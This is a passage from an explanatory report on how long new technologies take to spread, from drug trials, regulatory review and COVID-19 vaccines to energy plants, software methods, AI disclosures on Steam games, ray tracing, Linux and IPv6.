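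The reviewers doubted that the agreement between studies meant much. They suggested that citation records and people's memories become unreliable beyond a certain point, which would shorten the longest estimates and bring different studies' results closer together. They also objected to quoting a single average for a process that varies so much, and found that only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way to use in practice.

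The estimated return on medical research depends on the lag assumed. An evaluation of British research on heart disease estimated that health gains alone returned 9% a year on the investment, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rises to 13% with a 10-year lag and falls to 6% with a 25-year lag.

### One timeline for all four figures

The four figures are consistent when measured from the same starting point. In the table below, research on the drug's target takes off in year 0, and the drug is approved in year 36.

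| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years (Brown and colleagues) | first test in humans | approval | years 28 to 36 |
| 17 years (Balas and Boren) | researchers submit their results | doctors use the treatment | years 36 to 53, for a final trial that ends near approval |
| 24 years (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) | first description of the substance | first highly cited study of its benefits | from years 20–25 to years 44–49 |
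| 36 years (McNamee and colleagues) | research on the target takes off | approval | years 0 to 36 |

These figures are consistent because they cover different periods. The 8 years are the last part of the 36. The 24 years start when chemists first describe the compound, which is later than the start of the 36, and can end well after approval because many famous trials test drugs already on sale. The 17 years mostly come after approval.

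The positions are only illustrative, since each study used different treatments. Adding the 36 and 17 years to claim that medicine takes 53 years would repeat what the reviewers criticised in Balas and Boren.

A study by Eder and colleagues, which McNamee and colleagues used for comparison, provides a more direct check. It counted from the first paper to describe a drug's target or an early version of the drug, and found a median of 22 years to approval. For the drugs in both studies, the publication curve puts the start an average of 12 years earlier, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between 22 and 36 years.

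The 8-year and 36-year periods end when a drug is approved. An AI chatbot that anyone can buy is already past the equivalent stage, so it is best compared with a drug after approval, the period for which the evidence is weakest.

### The drugs that never arrive

The samples of Brown, McNamee and Cleary include only approved drugs, so their medians have survivorship bias. If 6.7% to 11.9% of the drugs that enter trials are approved, and half of those take longer than 8.3 years, a drug entering trials has about a 3% to 6% chance of approval within 8.3 years.

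*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) avoids the bias of studying only successful treatments by starting with promising discoveries. It followed 101 papers, published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly said a discovery could lead to a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to a published randomised trial, in which participants are assigned to treatments at random. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in wide use.

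The median time from promising discovery to use cannot be calculated for this group, because about 95% of the discoveries were still not in use after roughly two decades. A longer follow-up would probably not have changed that much, since discoveries that had not been studied in humans within 10 to 12 years rarely were later. Discoveries with an author from industry reached human trials about eight times as fast. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects that already looked most likely to succeed.

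Drugs' chances of approval have not improved over the long run. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications on drugs that entered human trials. The average failure rate was about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for groups that oppose animal testing or sell alternatives to it, but their recent figures agree with those of the data firms. The early figures are less reliable because they come from surveys that often covered fewer than 100 drugs.

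### What takes the time

Immature biology accounts for most of the 36 years. About 25 pass before research on the target is established, and 28 before anyone tests the drug on a person. For much of that time scientists were studying how the body works and had no drug in mind, so not all of it was delay. A faster trial system could remove at most the final 8 years.

Recruiting patients takes up much of the trial period. The median trial took 16.3 months to enrol its patients in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. At that pace, recruitment for three consecutive trials would take about 4 of the 10 years. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* attributes part of the pressure on enrolment times to cancer trials, which enrolled patients faster than before but made up a larger share of all trials. Brown and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took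 1.5 years longer than others, despite needing smaller trials, and name the difficulty of finding patients as one likely reason.

Companies also lose time between trials, while they study the results, raise money and decide whether to continue. Roland put these gaps at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022 after the pandemic. They grew by 3 months in 2025, to about 20 months, or a sixth of the total.

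The regulator's review takes 6 to 10 months when all goes well, which is less than a tenth of the trial years and about 2% of the 36 years. A drug that fails to win approval on the first attempt takes 1.8 years longer overall. Regulation adds more time than the review alone, because American law has required companies since 1962 to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Companies spend some of Phases 2 and 3 satisfying that rule, although they and doctors would want much of the same evidence anyway.

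About three and a half of the 10 years remain after subtracting recruitment, gaps and review. Patients spend part of that time taking the drug while researchers wait for the disease to respond, and the rest is spent setting up trials, analysing them and preparing the application. The wait for outcomes varies by disease. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease that progresses quickly. The trial follows each patient for 6 months and takes 37 months in all. It combines Phases 2 and 3, which typically take 6.7 years when run one after the other, so even for a disease that progresses this quickly, most of the saving comes from better organisation. Accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on early signs of benefit, is associated with a development time about 3 years shorter.

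Unlike the other causes, repeated failure adds nothing to the recorded time of a successful drug, which is counted from that drug's own first test. But it does lengthen the wait for patients whose disease has no treatment. At a success rate of 6.7%, about 10 drugs must enter trials for an even chance that at least one is approved, compared with 6 at a rate of 11.9%. Companies can run those trials at the same time, so failures don't necessarily add decades to the wait.

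That calculation assumes that each drug succeeds or fails independently, which is often untrue. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, mainly drugs that did not work or were not safe. Ten drugs that act on the same wrong target are likely to all fail, and patients then have to wait until researchers understand the disease better. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025, even though small companies that use AI did better in Phase 1.

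## Episodes in which the wait was shortened or lengthened

Some delays are unavoidable, such as the time a patient takes to respond to a drug, while others can be shortened, such as a company's search for money or a queue at the regulator. A recorded lag includes both kinds, which are easiest to tell apart when rules, money or urgency changed suddenly while the underlying science stayed much the same.

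### COVID-19 vaccines

A vaccine usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to the review *COVID-19 vaccines*. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Three days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the genetic sequence of their vaccine, and the first volunteer received it 63 days after that, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. By the end of the year, regulators around the world had authorised at least ten COVID-19 vaccines in some form, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

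| Stage | Usual time for a vaccine | Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a design | exploratory research, often years | 3 days |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 18 to 30 months | 63 days |
| First volunteer to authorisation | several years | 277 days |

Developers saved much of this time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Because most candidates fail, a company usually waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and leaves large-scale manufacturing until late. In 2020, testing and production overlapped. *Lessons from a crisis* describes how governments and other funders also backed several types of vaccine at once, so that one failure would not stop the effort.

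*Disease X ver1.0* describes an Australian team's plan, drawn up in early March 2020, to start full-scale production before it knew whether its vaccine worked. This meant paying for doses that might prove useless. The money came from the state of Queensland, the federal government and private donors. The team abandoned the vaccine in December 2020 because it made some volunteers test falsely positive for HIV.

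High infection rates shortened the Covid-19 vaccine trials. Researchers cannot estimate a vaccine's efficacy until enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. In the trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, there were 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, which implied an efficacy of 95%. Those cases accumulated in about four months because the virus was widespread. If it had been a tenth as common, a trial with the same number of volunteers would have taken roughly ten times as long, regardless of funding.

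Manufacturing sped up too, but supplying the world still took a long time. The Oxford vaccine reached its first volunteer 104 days after the virus's genome was published, its first patient outside a trial after 360 days and its billionth dose after 566, according to *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*. More than a third of the 566 days came after public use began. The same paper cites a model in which having factories, staff and materials ready in advance makes a billion doses available before the end of May 2020. But the first volunteer received a dose only on 23 April, so those doses would have sat in storage until the trials ended.

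Counting from January 2020 also leaves out the research that made a three-day design possible. Scientists had studied the related diseases SARS since 2003 and MERS since 2012, and already knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein on the virus's surface. The new virus was 79% genetically similar to the SARS virus and entered cells through the same receptor, as *An Overview of SARS-CoV-2 Etiopathogenesis and Recent Developments in COVID-19 Vaccines* notes.

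In 1990 researchers injected mice with messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries the instructions in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines, and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that made mRNA much less likely to provoke inflammation. The vaccines arrived 30 years after the mouse experiment, close to the median of 36 years that ordinary drugs take from the start of research on their targets. Money and urgency shortened the final stage of development from a decade to a year, but most of the earlier research was complete before the pandemic began.

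### User fees and the queue at the regulator

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire staff. The median review time fell from 26.6 months between 1980 and the new law to 9.9 months after 2012.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the fees shortened reviews, but there is better evidence that staffing mattered. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. The amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source, so the same amount of taxpayer money could presumably have shortened reviews as much.

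The fees grew from an average of $66 million a year in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017, and by 2018 they covered about 80% of reviewers' salaries, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). Critics worry that relying on companies' money will lead the agency to approve their drugs too readily. Olson (2002) linked the shorter reviews of the early 1990s to more reports of serious side effects, but the wider evidence on safety is mixed.

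*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* reports that drug review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, but the time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years. The part of that time before review must therefore have grown by roughly two years.

Stricter demands for evidence do not obviously explain the longer wait. The share of approvals that rested on at least two main trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017, while the median number of patients barely changed. Drugs for rare diseases rose from 18% to 41% of approvals. If each takes 1.5 years longer, as Brown and colleagues estimate, that shift accounts for only about four months of the increase. Slower recruitment and harder diseases may explain some of the rest.

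### Expedited approval

The FDA also has programmes that change what a company must do before approval. Under accelerated approval, it accepts early signs called surrogate endpoints, such as a shrinking tumour, that may predict a longer life. Breakthrough designation gives intensive guidance to companies whose drugs show large benefits in early tests. Brown and colleagues estimated how development times differed between drugs with and without each status, holding other recorded factors constant. They estimated that a typical drug took 9.1 years to develop.

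| Factor | Difference in clinical development time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 3.0 years shorter | 1.5 to 4.5 years shorter |
| Breakthrough designation | 1.3 years shorter | 0 to 2.6 years shorter |
| Rare-disease ("orphan") designation | 1.5 years longer | 0.4 to 2.6 years longer |
| More than one review cycle | 1.8 years longer | 0.4 to 3.2 years longer |

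Priority review, which sets the FDA a shorter deadline, cut reviews by 103 days but had no detectable effect on total development time. The FDA awards some companies vouchers for priority review, which they can sell. Buyers have still paid $100 million or more for a voucher, which brings the deadline forward by 120 days.

The FDA does not assign drugs to these programmes at random, so these estimates are associations. A drug gets breakthrough status for striking early results, and a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients to prove it, so such a drug would probably have moved quickly anyway. Accelerated approval is open only to drugs for serious diseases that have a usable early sign of benefit. A second review cycle takes time, but companies with ambiguous results are more likely to need one, and their trials may already have been slow.

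Accelerated approval also postpones some of the work, since companies usually have to confirm the benefit later. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, examined 188 approved uses of cancer drugs, 56 of which began with accelerated approval. They estimated a median of 42 months from accelerated to regular approval, slightly longer than the three years in Brown and colleagues' estimate. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that patients get these drugs sooner while doctors wait about as long as before for firm evidence.

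Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time measuring early signs saves. In their model, a trial that measures how long patients live takes 46 months. One that measures how long they live without their cancer growing takes 11 months less, and one that measures how many patients' tumours shrink takes 19 months less. These savings are a third to a half of the three-year association. The rest may come from companies skipping a Phase 3 trial before approval, or the drugs that qualify may be faster to test anyway.

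Faster drug approval has meant accepting weaker evidence. The FDA has approved cancer drugs on surrogate endpoints about 194 times since 1992, according to *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*. In about a third of these approvals, the FDA was using the endpoint for the first time in that type of cancer, and the endpoint's known link to survival was often weak or absent.

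### Drugs that long trials discourage

A long wait for evidence also affects which drugs companies try to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded a 3-year trial of a treatment for men whose cancer had spread, about 20% of whom survive five years. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for men whose cancer had not spread, about 80% of whom survive five years.

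Patents help to explain the difference. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years of protected sales. In the economists' model, if companies are no more impatient than society as a whole, the patent covers this share of a drug's useful life, with later years counting for less:

share = 1 - δ^(20 - t)

Here t is the number of years from patent to market, and δ is a yearly discount factor that combines interest with the risk that a better drug will appear. If δ is 0.9, the patent covers 83% of the drug's useful life when t is 3 and 19% when t is 18. The real gap is narrower for some drugs because American law can restore part of the lost patent time.

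Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 patient groups defined by cancer type and stage. Groups whose five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for cancers that had returned after treatment.

To test whether early cancers might simply offer fewer promising ideas, the economists looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. The FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and related measures as evidence in these cancers, so trials need not last longer when patients live longer. Among these cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. If blood cancers were easier to study for other reasons, they should also attract more trials than other cancers when survival is poor and trials are short anyway, but they do not.

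Comparing publicly and privately funded trials provides another check. A 10-percentage-point rise in survival was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials, but 13% fewer privately funded ones. Almost all the trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded.

*Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003 survival improved in both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, whereas gains in other cancers were concentrated among the deadliest. Budish and colleagues used this contrast to estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. The figure is rough, since it assumes that research on other cancers would have been as successful as research on blood cancers. The evidence that long waits shorten lives is stronger than the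 evidence for the size of the loss. The eight-year median leaves out projects that long trials discouraged, because a drug that nobody tries to develop never enters the records.

### Gas turbines in Britain and reactors in France

Energy policy has produced similarly abrupt changes. A combined-cycle gas power station uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, producing more electricity from the same fuel. Manufacturers sold the first large ones in 1970, to Japan and France, according to Gross and colleagues. European rules restricted burning gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Britain's first combined-cycle plant began operating in 1991, and by 1995 the country had about 8.5 GW, more than a fifth of its eventual peak of 33 GW. Widespread use took five years from the first British orders, around 1990.

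The restriction therefore accounts for at most 15 of the 46 years between invention and widespread use in Britain. It may account for fewer, because the rule ended just as the government was opening the electricity industry to competition. The new private companies wanted plants that were cheap and quick to build, while the state monopoly they replaced had preferred coal and nuclear power. One case is not enough to separate the effects of the two changes. The wait also made later growth easier, since British buyers could order equipment that other countries had been running for two decades and connect it to existing gas pipelines and power lines.

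The French state shortened the wait for nuclear power. The country's first commercial reactors started in 1959, but 15 years later nuclear power was still a minor source of electricity. After the 1973 oil crisis the government committed to a large nuclear programme, and the state-owned utility ordered reactors in long series without having to persuade private investors. Capacity rose from 8.6 GW in 1979 to 15 GW in 1980, passing a fifth of its 1999 peak of 63 GW.

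France thus crossed the threshold about six years after the 1974 decision, roughly the time it took to build a reactor. The programme removed most of the delay caused by hesitation but did little to shorten construction. The public carried the financial risk, and later reactors cost more per unit of capacity than early ones. France also relied on an American reactor design that was already in commercial use, so its rapid adoption, like Britain's, came after the technology's formative phase.

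### Which delays gave way

Waits for permission, funding or staff were the easiest delays to remove. Removing them mainly cost money, and the largest sums went on vaccines and reactors that might have failed. This did not always shorten the whole process, because another step could become the bottleneck, as happened in drug development, which still took eight years.

The wait for evidence was harder to shorten. The FDA could shorten it by accepting a less reliable measure of a drug's benefit, but this moved some of the risk from companies to patients. COVID-19 trials finished quickly with a reliable measure, but they depended on an infection rate that few diseases reach.

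None of these efforts shortened the basic research that came first. Even if every new drug went from first volunteer to approval in 277 days, as Moderna's vaccine did, the median time from the start of research on a drug's target to its approval would fall only from 36 years to about 29.

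## Software and games: from research idea to released product to common use

Finished software products usually spread quickly. But the ideas behind them have often spent decades in research first, and some software that works well still takes decades to spread.

### Seventeen years from concept to readiness

The best-known study of how long new software ideas take to become commonplace is *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle. They collected case histories, mostly of work that began in the 1960s and 1970s, and dated the six phases each technology went through. The table combines the accounts in Shaw's *What makes good research in software engineering?* (2002) and Locklear's *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019).

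| Phase | What happens | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Researchers explore ideas and frame the problem | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| Concept formulation | A research community forms and publishes solutions to parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration with a clear solution |
| Development and extension | Researchers try the technology out and generalise it | A version that people can use |
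| Internal enhancement | The developers apply it to real problems, stabilise it and write training material | Use outside the original group |
| External enhancement | Outsiders do the same | Substantial evidence that it is worth using |
| Popularization | Companies sell and support it | Use by 40%, then 70%, of the community |

Pfleeger (1999) reports in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* that the technologies took an average of 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23, to get from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin. That average is close to the median of 18 years from invention to first sale for the technologies in Gross and colleagues' list. The match with the 17 years that doctors quote is a coincidence.

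Redwine and Riddle also found that a technology took 7.5 years to become widely available after it was developed. The 17 years almost certainly include this period, since Shaw puts concept formulation and development at around 10 years, and 10 plus 7.5 is close to 17. Reaching common use takes longer than 17 years, because that figure stops where popularization starts. It also leaves out basic research, whose beginning is very hard to date.

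Another weakness of the average is that Redwine and Riddle were vague about what counts as a technology. Their cases include the Unix operating system, an Air Force regulation on buying software, and "software engineering principles", which is closer to a whole profession. It is unclear what an average means when it combines a regulation the Air Force could impose on its contractors with principles that nobody could impose on the world's programmers.

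Locklear lists dates for 14 technologies, only six of which had reached popularization by 1985. The 17-year average covers only completed cases, so it is probably too low.

Most of these technologies were ways of making software, and programmers had to change how they worked to use them. Redwine and Riddle found that people adopted a technology almost immediately if they already felt a pressing need for it, and fairly quickly if it was a small extension of something familiar. Training costs slowed adoption, as did experienced staff who felt threatened by a change to methods they had used competently for years.

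Source control, which records every change to a program, was plainly useful but slow to become common. One such system, CVS, dates from the late 1980s, but Coding Horror's *Fifty Years of Software Development*, which is one programmer's recollection, puts common use at about 1999. By then Microsoft had bundled a rival tool with its main programming package, and a popular website was about to do the same for CVS.

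Companies sometimes adopt software methods before there is evidence that they work, as heart doctors did with lidocaine, and no regulator prevents this. Pfleeger notes that many adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for improving how firms develop software, well before anyone had measured whether it helped. Others bought tools for automating software design that their makers later withdrew from sale.

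### Research that waited for computers to catch up

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe even longer waits in *Information Technology Innovation* (2020). They report that an early research insight can take decades to lead to a successful product, and that research areas often go quiet before they revive.

Neural networks are the technology behind today's AI. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the first computational models of neurons to 1943 and a recognisably modern version to 1960. Neural networks did not overtake other methods at labelling images until 2012. The National Academies attribute their revival to new algorithms, new sources of training data and large advances in computing power.

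Companies developed virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one expensive computer. Academics reinvented the idea in the 1990s to run several software environments on one microprocessor, and cloud computing now depends on virtual machines.

The National Academies were arguing for long-term research funding and chose examples that eventually succeeded. These examples show that software ideas can take decades to succeed, but not how often that happens.

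### Why finished software spreads quickly

Products can turn over far faster than the methods behind them. Pfleeger reports that in 1997, half of Hewlett-Packard's revenue came from products introduced in the previous two years. Hewlett-Packard sold a lot of hardware, and pure software has several advantages that could make turnover even faster.

Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. A maker of solar panels has to build factories before it can supply more customers, while a software company can supply a thousand customers or a million with the same file. This is less true of programs that run on the seller's computers, as chatbots do, because each extra user adds to the computing bill.

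Most customers also already own the necessary device. The National Academies counted more than 3 billion smartphones in use by 2020, so ChatGPT could spread around the world almost at once without anyone buying new equipment. The mobile phone took 16 years after its first sale in the United States to reach a fifth of its peak.

Updates then arrive over the network. In November 2018, three companies released, within three days, the software updates needed for a new lighting effect in the game *Battlefield V*. *First NVIDIA RTX Content Arrives With Battlefield V & FFXV Benchmark* (Williams, 2018) reports that Microsoft reissued the necessary version of Windows on 12 November. The chipmaker NVIDIA released a driver, the program that controls its graphics card, on 13 November, according to NVIDIA's *Battlefield V DXR Real-Time Ray Tracing Available Now*. The game's own update followed on 14 November.

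Software companies can also repair faults after release. Microsoft had withdrawn that version of Windows right after first issuing it, then fixed it and released it again. A drug company cannot take back a dose a patient has swallowed, so it has to find problems beforehand.

Finally, most software needs no official approval. Developers released 21,170 games in 2025 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, according to figures in GamesRadar's *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* (2026). By comparison, the FDA approves about 40 innovative drugs a year. Valve, which owns Steam, checks each game before it goes on sale, and releases have grown so fast that its queue now forces some developers to postpone their launches. Even a light check can become a bottleneck when the number of products rises sharply.

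These advantages usually come together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Why games are the easiest case

Games have all of these advantages and a few more. Players can try games that might not work because they risk only the purchase price and an evening, whereas a company with a bad accounting system may be unable to pay its staff.

Game players also want novelty and often look for a different game when they finish one, while an office that has learned one spreadsheet program would usually prefer to keep it. Playing a new game doesn't require retraining a workforce or redesigning jobs.

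Games often fail, but developers keep releasing them. *Three years of AI on Steam* counted 53,597 games released between mid-2023 and mid-2026. The top 1% took about 94% of the estimated revenue, and about 28% of games had no reviews at all, which suggests almost no sales. The median game with at least one review earned around $300. These revenue figures are rough because they assume 30 sales per review, all at full price, but even if they were off by several times, most games would still have earned very little. A hobbyist whose game fails loses mostly time, while a large studio can lose hundreds of millions of dollars on one failure.

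Developing a game takes much longer than releasing it. A simple game can take one person a few months, a small commercial game perhaps one to three years, and a big-budget game usually three to six. Some take longer, such as the farming game *Stardew Valley*, which one man spent about four and a half years making, and the western *Red Dead Redemption 2*, which took Rockstar about eight. Studios don't have to register when they start work, so typical development times are much less certain than the lengths of drug trials, which the FDA records. A studio that began a four-year project when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would only be finishing it now.

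### Half of new Steam games disclose AI

Games also provide an unusually detailed record of how fast generative AI is entering a product. Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to state on a game's Steam page whether it contains AI-generated content. A Reddit user called ploz analyzed about 63,600 releases and found that 1.7% of new games disclosed such content in that first month. Rantzau reports in *Steam* that the share reached 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) also gives the 49.9% figure.

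Other counts are broadly similar. GamesRadar's figures work out to 12% of the games released in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 42% so far in 2026. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* gives 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026.

If every game could eventually use AI, the ceiling K in the logistic formula is 100%. The ratio of games with the notice to games without it rose from 0.36 to almost exactly 1 in the year to October 2026, so the growth rate r is about 1.0 per year. At that rate, the share of games with the notice takes a little over four years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 7.7 years for internet addresses within a country.

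The ceiling is always a guess at this stage. In mid-2026 fragwyz projected that the share would reach about 50% in 2027 or 2028, and one of the two models behind that projection had it levelling off there. The share reached 50% in October. The two counts differ slightly because fragwyz tried to exclude notices that developers added after release, but the forecast still looks too slow.

The 50% also overstates how much AI there is in the games people play, because a single generated picture is enough to require a notice. In ploz's analysis, 63% of the notices mentioned artwork, 30% mentioned text or translation, and only 3% mentioned content that AI generates while the game is running. Studios that released at least ten games in 2026 disclosed AI in 68% of them, compared with 37% for developers with one release. Counting releases gives studios with many games more weight, so the share of developers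 who use AI is lower than the share of games that contain it.

Few of the AI games are popular. The notice appears on 47% of games with fewer than ten reviews and 14% of games with at least 1,000. Age may explain part of this gap, since older games have had longer to collect reviews and came out when AI was rarer. But when fragwyz compared games released in the same month, those with AI were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews. By fragwyz's estimate, games with AI made up 10% to 27% of sales in late 2025 and 2026, well below their share of releases.

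The count leaves out some AI use. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* reports that Valve's revised form focuses on what players see and hear rather than on the tools developers use behind the scenes. A studio whose programmers rely on AI coding assistants may therefore have nothing to declare. The disclosures are also self-reported, and some developers presumably don't mention their AI use.

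### Ray tracing, from 1980 to 2018

Even in games, slow hardware can delay an idea for a long time. Ray tracing draws realistic light, including reflections and shadows. Turner Whitted, then at Bell Laboratories, set out its modern form in 1980 in *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display*. His method works backwards from the viewer. For each dot in the picture, the computer follows a ray from the viewer's eye to the first surface it meets. From there it sends out more rays, towards the lights and towards other surfaces, where they can branch again. The computer needs the whole tree of rays to work out the colour of one dot.

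The computer graphics textbook *Physically Based Rendering* describes Whitted's early ray-traced images as markedly different from any before them. They were also very slow to make. Whitted recalled in Techgage's *The Path To Real-Time Ray Tracing* that one took 74 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a fast computer for its time.

A game that shows 60 pictures a second has a sixtieth of a second to draw each one. Drawing Whitted's image in that time requires a computer about 266,000 times as fast as his, which is about 18 doublings in speed. If speed doubles every two years, a pace often quoted for chips, that would take 36 years, until 2016.

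On 20 August 2018, NVIDIA announced graphics chips with special circuits for ray tracing (Burnes, 2018, *NVIDIA RTX Platform Brings Real-Time Ray Tracing and AI*). *Battlefield V* added the effect 86 days later. Its publisher, EA, calls it the first video game to use real-time ray tracing (*The Stunning Effects of Ray Tracing Come to Battlefield V on PC*).

The close match between 2016 and 2018 is partly luck. Modern games have sharper pictures and far more complicated scenes than Whitted's, which should have made the wait longer. But the first release used ray tracing only for reflections, and the new circuits traced rays much faster than ordinary ones. Still, a shortage of computing power explains most of the 38 years. The 86 days are less impressive than they look, because NVIDIA was already working with game studios when it announced the chips.

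Ray tracing reached films long before games because film studios could wait longer for each image. A studio can spend hours on a single image, since the audience sees it only when the film is finished. NVIDIA describes ray tracing as part of the special effects in practically every modern film.

Widespread use did not come in 2018 either. Players could download the new version of Windows and the driver, but they had to buy the graphics card. Part of the upgrade therefore spread at the slower pace of physical goods, which people replace every few years.

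### Business systems, Unix and Linux

Software spreads more slowly when buyers have to change how they work. A firm that replaces its payroll or stock-control system has to move its records, retrain its staff, and often run the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one. AI chatbots and coding tools require less of this work because one employee can start using them alone.

Large public buyers can be slow before anyone writes code. A small studio could finish a game in two years. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, listed spending that long on excessively detailed requirements as one of the department's habits.

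Unix, the operating system among Redwine and Riddle's cases, shows how the measured time to adoption depends on the milestone used. Bell Laboratories began developing it in 1969. Redwine and Riddle date its popularization to 1982, 13 years later, while Brooks counts 15 years until commercial versions shipped. Programmers began Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, in 1991. Brooks recalls that every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but that Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, after 21 years. Linux now runs on most of the computers behind online services and on billions of mobile devices.

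Brooks uses this history to argue that software generally takes 20 years or more to reach large scale. But Microsoft's adoption of Linux is an odd endpoint, because the company sold a competing system and had every reason to be among the last to adopt. Linux was already common on web servers by the early 2000s, and the first phone to run Android, which is built on Linux, went on sale in 2008. Either date gives a wait of less than 20 years.

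Linux is still rare on office desktops, although it is free and has been good enough for most work for years. An office that switches has to replace other programs and retrain people who are content with what they have. Phone buyers didn't have to decide whether to switch because the manufacturer had already installed Linux, and most owners have never heard of it.

### Safety-critical code

Software that flies an aircraft or controls a pacemaker takes longer to release than a game because a regulator has to approve it and a fault can kill someone before the maker can send out a repair. Its developers have to gather evidence that it is safe before release, as drug companies do.

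One way to get that evidence is formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. Redwine and Riddle found that formal verification, the central technique, had not reached popularization by 1985. The National Academies report that it came into practical use years later, once researchers had made the tools more useful and buyers had come to value protection against attacks. Official pressure alone had not been enough. Britain's Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems in the 1990s, but Pfleeger noted little evidence of their benefits and no agreement on what counted as a benefit.

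### IPv6 and the problem of shared standards

The slowest well-documented case is a change to the internet's addresses. Every device needs a numerical address to send and receive data. The original system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by 1990 engineers could see that the addresses would run out. In 1994 they settled on the design of a replacement, IPv6, which has far more addresses than anyone is likely to need, and in 1998 they published the first complete specification. Huston (2025) recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the change would take longer than five years.

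The move to IPv6 is now about half done. Google found that 50.1% of its users connected over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half, though it then fell back to between 45% and 50% (Jacobs, *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time*). The network company Cloudflare measures traffic instead of users and finds about 40%. APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the share of users at 42% and attributes the gap with Google mainly to its own method, which weights each country by its number of internet users (APNIC, *Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026).

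By APNIC's measure, IPv6 rose from 0.5% of users in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018, and it has gained about 3 percentage points a year since. It therefore passed 20% around the end of 2018, about 20 years after it was specified and 24 years after its design was chosen. IPv6 spread no faster than the LCD television or the cash machine in Gross and colleagues' list.

At 3 percentage points a year, IPv6 would take until about 2045 to gain the remaining 58 points. Huston's projection from 2024 data gave the same year, so two more years of growth have not moved the projected date earlier. A straight-line projection is crude, though, because the last users are often the slowest to switch and companies might abandon IPv4 all at once.

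IPv6 spread slowly because it offered no benefit to anyone who adopted it alone, even though it has nearly every advantage that speeds up other software. It costs almost nothing to copy, runs on devices people already own, arrives in ordinary updates, and needs no regulator's approval.

APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains why networks were slow to adopt IPv6. The designers changed as little as possible, so IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4. The two systems also couldn't communicate directly, so a network that adopted IPv6 had to run and pay for both. App makers saw no point in supporting IPv6 until operating systems did, operating-system makers were waiting for internet providers, and the providers were waiting for apps.

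Operating system makers adopted IPv6 first, but their users then had IPv6-capable devices on IPv4 networks. Engineers tried sending IPv6 traffic inside IPv4 packets. One such method failed in 20% to 30% of attempts and another in about 40%, which damaged IPv6's reputation.

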